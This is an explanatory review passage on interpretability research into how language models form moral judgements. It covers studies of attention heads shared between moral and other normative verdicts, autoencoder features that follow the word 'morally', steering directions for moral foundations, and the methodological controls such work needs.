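The experiment proposed at the end of the last section needs a mechanism that researchers can remove without affecting other judgements. A language model may have no such mechanism. When it completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", it might use the same components it uses to label a remark rude or a shortcut unwise.

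In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out that this prompt concerns morality, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could therefore respond to moral content, to judgement by any norm, or just to that word.

The first two possibilities correspond to an old debate in moral psychology. Turiel argued in 1983 that moral judgement is a domain of its own, and that people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention by how serious they are, how generally they apply, and whether they depend on an authority. On his account, people judge that hitting a classmate is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that calling the teacher by her first name is fine if she allows it. Haidt (2001) and Sripada and Stich (2007) instead treat moral judgement as one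 use of a broader capacity for evaluating conduct. Experiments on language models cannot settle how people judge. Liga and colleagues take no side in the debate, but they use the distinction to design their controls.

### Pairs, prompts and shares

They tested seven models from 2024 in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, along with the instruction-tuned version of each. In each of these 14 models, they first searched for the ten attention heads whose effects differed most between 73 moral pairs of prompts and 32 neutral ones. They then tested those heads on new minimal pairs of phrases, in which one phrase is better than the other:

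| Kind of pair | Number | Better phrase | Worse phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Normative | 107 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

"Normative" here refers to standards of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence quality, rather than morality. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs of phrases. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed on both the better phrase and the kind of standard. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative ones.

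Each phrase appears in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is", so the word "morally" is the cue. Both prompts begin with two sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, so that the model is likely to continue with a word of praise or criticism. The model's score for a phrase is the total probability it gives to 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 negative words. Its preference for the better of the two phrases is that phrase's score minus the other's.

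To measure a head's effect, e, the researchers run the model on the worse phrase, copy in the head's output from the better phrase, and record how much the score changes. They then calculate

share of head h = |e_h| / sum of |e| over all heads
ratio = average share on moral pairs / average share on normative pairs

Suppose the effects of all heads add up to 3 on a moral pair and 2 on a normative pair, and the ten chosen heads contribute 0.6 to the first total and 0.4 to the second. Their share is 20% on both pairs, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.

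The three possibilities predict different patterns:

| The heads respond to | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Largest share on moral pairs | Largest share on moral pairs |
| Judgement by any norm | Equal on moral and normative pairs, smaller on descriptive ones | The same |
| The word "morally" | Equal on all pairs | No more than other heads |

### The same heads for moral and other norms

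With the cue, the ratio averaged 1.00 over the 14 models (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the cue, it averaged 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models, Liga and colleagues decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to call the heads specifically moral, and both intervals lie inside that range.

The second interval excludes 1, which suggests that the heads matter slightly less for moral pairs when the cue is absent. But the interval included 1 when the researchers used log-odds instead of probabilities (ratio 0.98) and when they copied outputs from the worse phrase into the better one (ratio 1.03).

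The average is also more certain than the result for any one model. With the cue, the lowest ratio for an individual model was 0.83 and the highest was 1.22. Without it, the lowest was 0.70 and the highest 1.08. Only 8 of the 14 models had an interval entirely within the chosen range with the cue, and 5 did without it.

Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they do not simply respond to that word. The wording has a small effect, though. In prompts that kept the cue but left out the two opening sentences, the ratio rose to 1.12. It was about the same with "ethically" (1.14) and somewhat lower with "socially" (1.08).

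The heads' share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones (the ratio was 1.19 with the cue and 1.21 without it). This could be because the heads respond to norms rather than to good and bad in general, or because the descriptive phrases were all about things while the normative ones were about people. To separate these explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote 66 more descriptive pairs and used 58 of them. In these pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody's conduct is at issue.

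| Comparison of shares | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Normative pairs / descriptive pairs about a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Descriptive pairs about a person / about a thing | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Whether the phrase is about a person accounts for the whole difference without the cue and about half of it with the cue. The heads therefore seem to contribute to evaluation in general, and somewhat more when a person is involved. Language models checked these extra pairs instead of the human annotators, so this result is less secure than the main one.

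Ablation shows that the models need these heads. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced the preference for the better phrase by these amounts (medians over the models):

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Normative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 23% | 28% |
| Without the cue | 18% | 21% |

On the moral pairs, removing ten random heads reduced performance by about 1% on average, and removing ten random heads from the same layers as the chosen heads reduced it by 2% to 3%. In 10 of the 14 models, removing the chosen heads reduced performance more than removing any of the random sets.

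Removing the ten heads had a larger effect on sentences from outside the study. The researchers took 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, a set of test questions about everyday morality. Removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in score between the two groups, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

Removing the heads had a less reliable effect when the answer contained no evaluative word. The researchers showed the model both phrases as options A and B and asked it to choose. Removing the heads reduced the preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs, but the effect exceeded that of every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In two instruction-tuned models, the preference increased. The finding therefore applies mainly to judgements expressed in words such as "good" and "wrong".

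These losses also explain only part of moral judgement. Most of the preference remains after the ten heads are removed, though self-repair may hide some of their contribution. The heads act mostly through later components. Direct logit attribution put their direct contribution to the answer at only about 2% of the logit difference with the cue, so a study that relied on that method would almost have missed them.

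One head can carry several kinds of information, so moral and other judgements could share heads without sharing a mechanism. Two further results make a common mechanism more likely. In the later layers, largely the same neurons change when conduct becomes unacceptable in moral and normative pairs, and the changes for the two kinds of pair correlate at 0.70 to 0.94. Liga and colleagues also added the average difference between acceptable and unacceptable normative phrases to the hidden state, which raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models.

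Two strongly overlapping directions could also explain the second result, although a single verdict direction is the simpler explanation. The directions for moral and normative verdicts had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94, so if they are separate, a change along either would also produce a large change along the other, as in the earlier example of position and the pointer.

### Three errors that make components look moral

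The initial search suggested instead that most heads in some models were moral. Liga and colleagues describe three corrections that removed this impression.

The first was to compare each head's share of the total effect instead of its raw effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones. But the effects of all heads summed to 3.5 on an average moral pair and 1.6 on an average neutral one. A head that always supplied 1% of the total would therefore have an effect of 0.035 on moral pairs and 0.016 on neutral ones, more than a twofold difference even though its share was the same. For the head with the largest difference in this model, the moral-to-neutral ratio fell from 4.6 in raw effects to 2.4 in shares.

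The second correction was to use controls with the same form as the moral prompts. The neutral pairs were about matters such as the weather in Paris, ended in phrases such as "is typically" and used different answer words for scoring. A component that responded to any of these differences would therefore seem to respond to morality. When Liga and colleagues used normative pairs that also ended in "is morally", with the same answer words, the average raw effect of a head on moral pairs was only 1.03 times its effect on the controls, down from 2.25 with the neutral pairs. This pilot could not show whether the ending, the answer words or the subject matter caused the original difference.

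A test on sparse autoencoder features isolated the ending. The researchers took 91 features of Llama 3.2 1B that separated moral from neutral prompts, exchanged the last words of the prompts, and measured the features' average activation:

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Comparing moral prompts that end in "morally" with neutral prompts that end in "typically" gives a ratio of 150 to 1. The ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1 when both end in "morally", so nearly all of the apparent response to moral content was a response to that word.

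The third correction was to choose components on one set of pairs and test them on another. Suppose none of 512 heads is selective for moral content, so every true ratio is 1, but chance gives the measured ratios a standard deviation of 0.2. The ten heads with the highest ratios would average almost 1.5 on the pairs used to choose them, but about 1 on new pairs.

New pairs alone do not solve the problem, because any two kinds of prompt use the heads in slightly different proportions. Heads chosen on moral pairs may therefore do slightly better on other moral pairs for reasons unrelated to morality. To check this, Liga and colleagues also made the opposite selection, choosing heads on half of the normative pairs and testing whether they favoured the other half:

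| Prompt | Chosen on moral pairs: moral/normative ratio | Chosen on normative pairs: normative/moral ratio |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Without the cue | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| With the cue, no opening sentences | 1.18 | 0.93 |

The first column is clearly higher only in the last row, where the wording again seems to matter. If heads for moral content existed, it should be clearly higher in every row.

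A new search on the better-matched pairs found no group of heads whose selectivity for moral content exceeded what the same kind of search found between two other kinds of norm. This answers the objection that the original search might have missed specifically moral heads because it used raw effects and poorly matched controls.

According to Liga and colleagues, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) called neurons moral if their activation differed between moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control. Removing such neurons can show that they matter for moral answers, but researchers must also test the effect on judgements of manners or prudence to show that the neurons are specifically moral.

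### Features that follow the word "morally"

The features behaved differently from the heads. On the new pairs, when both phrases ended in "is morally", the features that had separated moral from neutral prompts were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones across 14 sparse autoencoders. Without those words, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level.

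Liga and colleagues also tested other cues. The features were about four-fifths as active when the prompt ended in "ethically" and about half as active when it ended in "socially". They were hardly more active when the sentence started with "Morally speaking" than when there was no cue. The features therefore seem to respond to a word at the end of the prompt, most strongly when it is a moral one.

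The heads therefore fit a broader form of the second possibility, judgement by any norm, one that also includes good and bad fortune. These features fit the third. A researcher who studied only the features and called them the model's moral mechanism would be mistaken, because they detect words such as "morally" and do not evaluate the conduct. Detecting such words may still help the model predict text, since "morally" makes some continuations more likely than others.

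The features are also weak evidence of what a model lacks. With the cue, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reconstructed the difference between the two phrases of a pair less accurately than assuming no difference would. A moral feature could exist in the part of the hidden state that the autoencoders failed to capture.

Another search gave a more positive result. Liga and colleagues counted the features that distinguished moral from normative pairs and compared that count with the number that distinguished some kinds of norm from others. The moral distinction involved more features in 12 of the 14 autoencoders with the cue, but in only 3 without it. The cue may draw attention to something specific to morality, or it may suit the moral phrases better.

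### Information about the kind of norm

The models can distinguish the standards, even though they treat them alike. The researchers gave each model five examples, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and asked it to complete the sentence. The most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance.

The researchers tested whether this information influences the verdict by using a Jacobian lens in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens replaces the later layers with a linear approximation, which shows roughly which words a hidden state makes more likely. It also provides a direction in the hidden state for moral words. Removing that direction, or swapping it for the direction of another standard, reduced the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models.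 The preference in other pairs fell less or not at all.

This is fairly good evidence that information about the kind of norm has a small causal role. The researchers built the direction from words for the standards, not from the test phrases, so selection on the same pairs cannot explain the result.

The fall might still depend on topic, since moral phrases mention children, theft and injury more often. Liga and colleagues examined this possibility for other components, the neurons that distinguish moral from normative pairs. They wrote matched cases that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off with your child's seatbelt unfastened or with your own unfastened. Removing the neurons weakened both judgements by similar amounts, so these neurons seem to respond more to the situation than to the moral standard.

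The models' answers did distinguish the matched cases. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference was larger when the consequence fell on someone else, and it was not significantly smaller in any of the 28. The components found so far explain little of this difference.

The 2% to 11% and the 18% to 23% lost when the ten heads are removed can't be compared as the weights of a moral and a general mechanism. The first figure comes from changing one direction at one layer, and the second from replacing ten heads at every position except the first. Information about the kind of norm might also act through those same heads. In each model, a classifier could identify the kind of norm from their output, with a median accuracy of 83%, though it did equally well with the output of ten random heads. Comparable weights would require the four runs described earlier, with both mechanisms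 intact, each removed alone, and both removed.

### Separate directions for different moral concerns

Other researchers have found distinct moral concepts inside language models, which seems to conflict with a shared mechanism for evaluation. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and calculated a direction for each concern from short descriptions of wrongdoing:

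direction for care = average hidden state for care − average hidden state for the comparison

The comparison was either the other concerns or breaches of social norms, a control that also draws on Turiel's distinction.

Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern differed from the social-norm baseline by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations along the relevant direction, measured at the best layer of each base model. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.71 means that a random post from the higher group scores above a random post from the lower group about 69% of the time. The concepts are therefore separable, but the posts overlap considerably. The figures are somewhat too high if the same posts were used to choose the best layer.

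Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the hidden state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. They conclude that models separate moral concerns into several dimensions and do not reduce them all to harm.

This does not contradict the finding about shared heads, because the subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. Suppose that the hidden state represents each case as a verdict plus the kind of norm:

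(bad conduct + care) − (bad conduct + convention) = care − convention

The shared verdict cancels out, so the method can find information specific to care but cannot show that the model lacks a general mechanism for judging conduct.

The effects of the two sets of interventions are harder to reconcile. Liga and colleagues calculated a similar direction by subtracting the models' representations of normative phrases from those of moral ones. Adding it made the models more likely to call a matter moral, but it also lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase, not just moral ones. The results may differ because answering a questionnaire about values depends more on recognising the kind of concern, while judging a phrase depends more on whether the conduct is good or bad. The difference might also come from the prompts or from the larger models in the first study.

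Adding a direction also shows that it can change an answer, but not how much the model relies on it in a normal run. So the strong steering effects that Yu and colleagues report are compatible with the direction having a small weight.

Post-training changed the strength of these effects but did not create the directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning more than tripled the average response to steering, from 0.41 to 1.42 on the study's scale, but in the Qwen models it reduced the response by a factor of about two to four. A weight measured on a base model may therefore be wrong for its instruction-tuned version.

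Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for what the concerns have in common. For each of six concerns, the sixth being liberty, he trained a separate probe to distinguish moral sentences about that concern from matched neutral sentences, mainly in a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26. If each direction consists of a part shared by all six and a part of its own, the shared part accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

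For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built probes for six non-moral properties: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so he concludes that the shared part is moral relative to these controls. But most of these properties don't involve evaluation, and experiments by Liga and colleagues suggest that probes for rude, unwise and ugly things might share a similar part. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that his controls do not rule out a general response to emotional or evaluative content. His results therefore fit a moral mechanism and a general one about equally well.

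Controls can mislead here too. Comparing six non-moral properties with the same set of neutral sentences produced directions with an average cosine of 0.53, twice that of the moral ones. The directions' common part came from the shared comparison group, not from the properties.

He trained probes to distinguish neutral text from dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as care and authority. The directions for the two concerns together explained about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for unrelated concerns, and in most cases they contributed about equally. This equal balance means that both concerns help identify the dilemma. It doesn't measure their relative weights in the verdict, which could still depend almost entirely on one of them.

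*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) disputes that models represent moral distinctions well. It analyses 23 models and argues that they compress distinct moral concepts until they are inherently indifferent to the distinctions. The weaker separations in the Reddit experiment are partly consistent with that view. But the models that Liga and colleagues tested usually named the right standard when asked, so the information is at least available to them.

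### Ethical labels and the wording of a dilemma

Counting a model's moral components is a poor way to estimate their weight. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's active neurons on 54 moral prompts using Transluce, a tool that generates a description of what each neuron responds to. Only about 5% of the neurons it listed had descriptions related to ethics.

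That share was similar across the kinds of prompt, but neurons with ethical labels were more prominent in trolley problems, in which the model can sacrifice one person to save five. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation, the first one with an ethical label was typically third for trolley problems and ninth for other dilemmas and role-playing scenarios. Some prominent neurons instead had descriptions that reflected the setting of the prompt, such as the lever or other device that diverts the trolley.

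Dasdan and colleagues propose that a prompt's vocabulary determines which group of features leads, and that this group sets the frame within which the model produces its answer. They call this frame-conditioned moral computation. If they are right, replacing a lever with a button in the prompt might change the model's verdict, even though the same people would live or die.

They present this as a hypothesis because they observed the neurons without intervening on them. A 5% share or third place in a ranking does not measure causal weight. A neuron that responds to "lever" may not influence the verdict at all, while a few neurons with ethical labels may influence it strongly. Neurons without such labels could also carry out the moral reasoning.

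The answers vary enough to make the hypothesis worth testing. Of the 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended not intervening and 11 gave no definite recommendation. But the researchers kept only one response per prompt, so some of this variation may come from random sampling.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was also one of the 14 models in the study of shared heads. In that study, wording clearly affected the features, as this hypothesis predicts. The cue also delayed the verdict, which typically formed about halfway through the layers without the cue and two-thirds of the way through with it. Yet the same heads were important in both cases. Wording can therefore change which features are active and when the verdict forms without replacing the components that produce the verdict.

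A researcher could test the stronger claim by swapping the features for "lever" and "button" between two otherwise identical dilemmas. If the verdict changes with the features, the setting affects the verdict. If it stays the same, those features probably just describe the scene.

### Equal shares and the balance between rival mechanisms

The ratio of 1.00 compares one group of heads on two kinds of prompt. It does not measure the balance between rival influences on a moral verdict, such as concern for outcomes and refusal to harm. If both influences act through these ten heads, the heads could have a measured share of 20% on every pair even if that share came entirely from concern for outcomes on one pair and entirely from refusal to harm on another.

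The formula also ignores whether a head raises or lowers the score. Five heads that each raise it by 0.1 and five that each lower it by 0.1 have the same total share as ten heads that each raise it by 0.1, even though the raising and lowering heads work against each other.

The pairs contain little conflict because Liga and colleagues kept only those for which at least four of five annotators agreed on the better phrase and on the kind of standard. They are therefore useful for testing whether the components are specifically moral, but poor for testing how a model resolves a dilemma. The dilemmas used for process dissociation and the CNI model suit that question better because they vary norms and consequences separately. A researcher could patch the ten heads with activations from a version of a dilemma that changes only the consequences, then from one that changes only the norm. The two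 changes in the logit gap would show how much of each influence passes through these heads.

The results may also not generalise to other prompts and models. The main prompts are short English phrases for the model to complete. Even the instruction-tuned models received them as plain text, without their usual chat format, so the study does not cover advice in a conversation or decisions made after written reasoning. The largest model has 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The result was weaker for choices between two options, so the same heads may not matter in other settings.

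The researchers planned the two main ratios in advance, but the ablations, the ETHICS test and the lens experiment were exploratory. The study is a recent preprint, and it seems no one has independently replicated it yet. Liga and colleagues have released their pairs, ratings and code, so other researchers can test larger models and add dilemmas in which the norms conflict.
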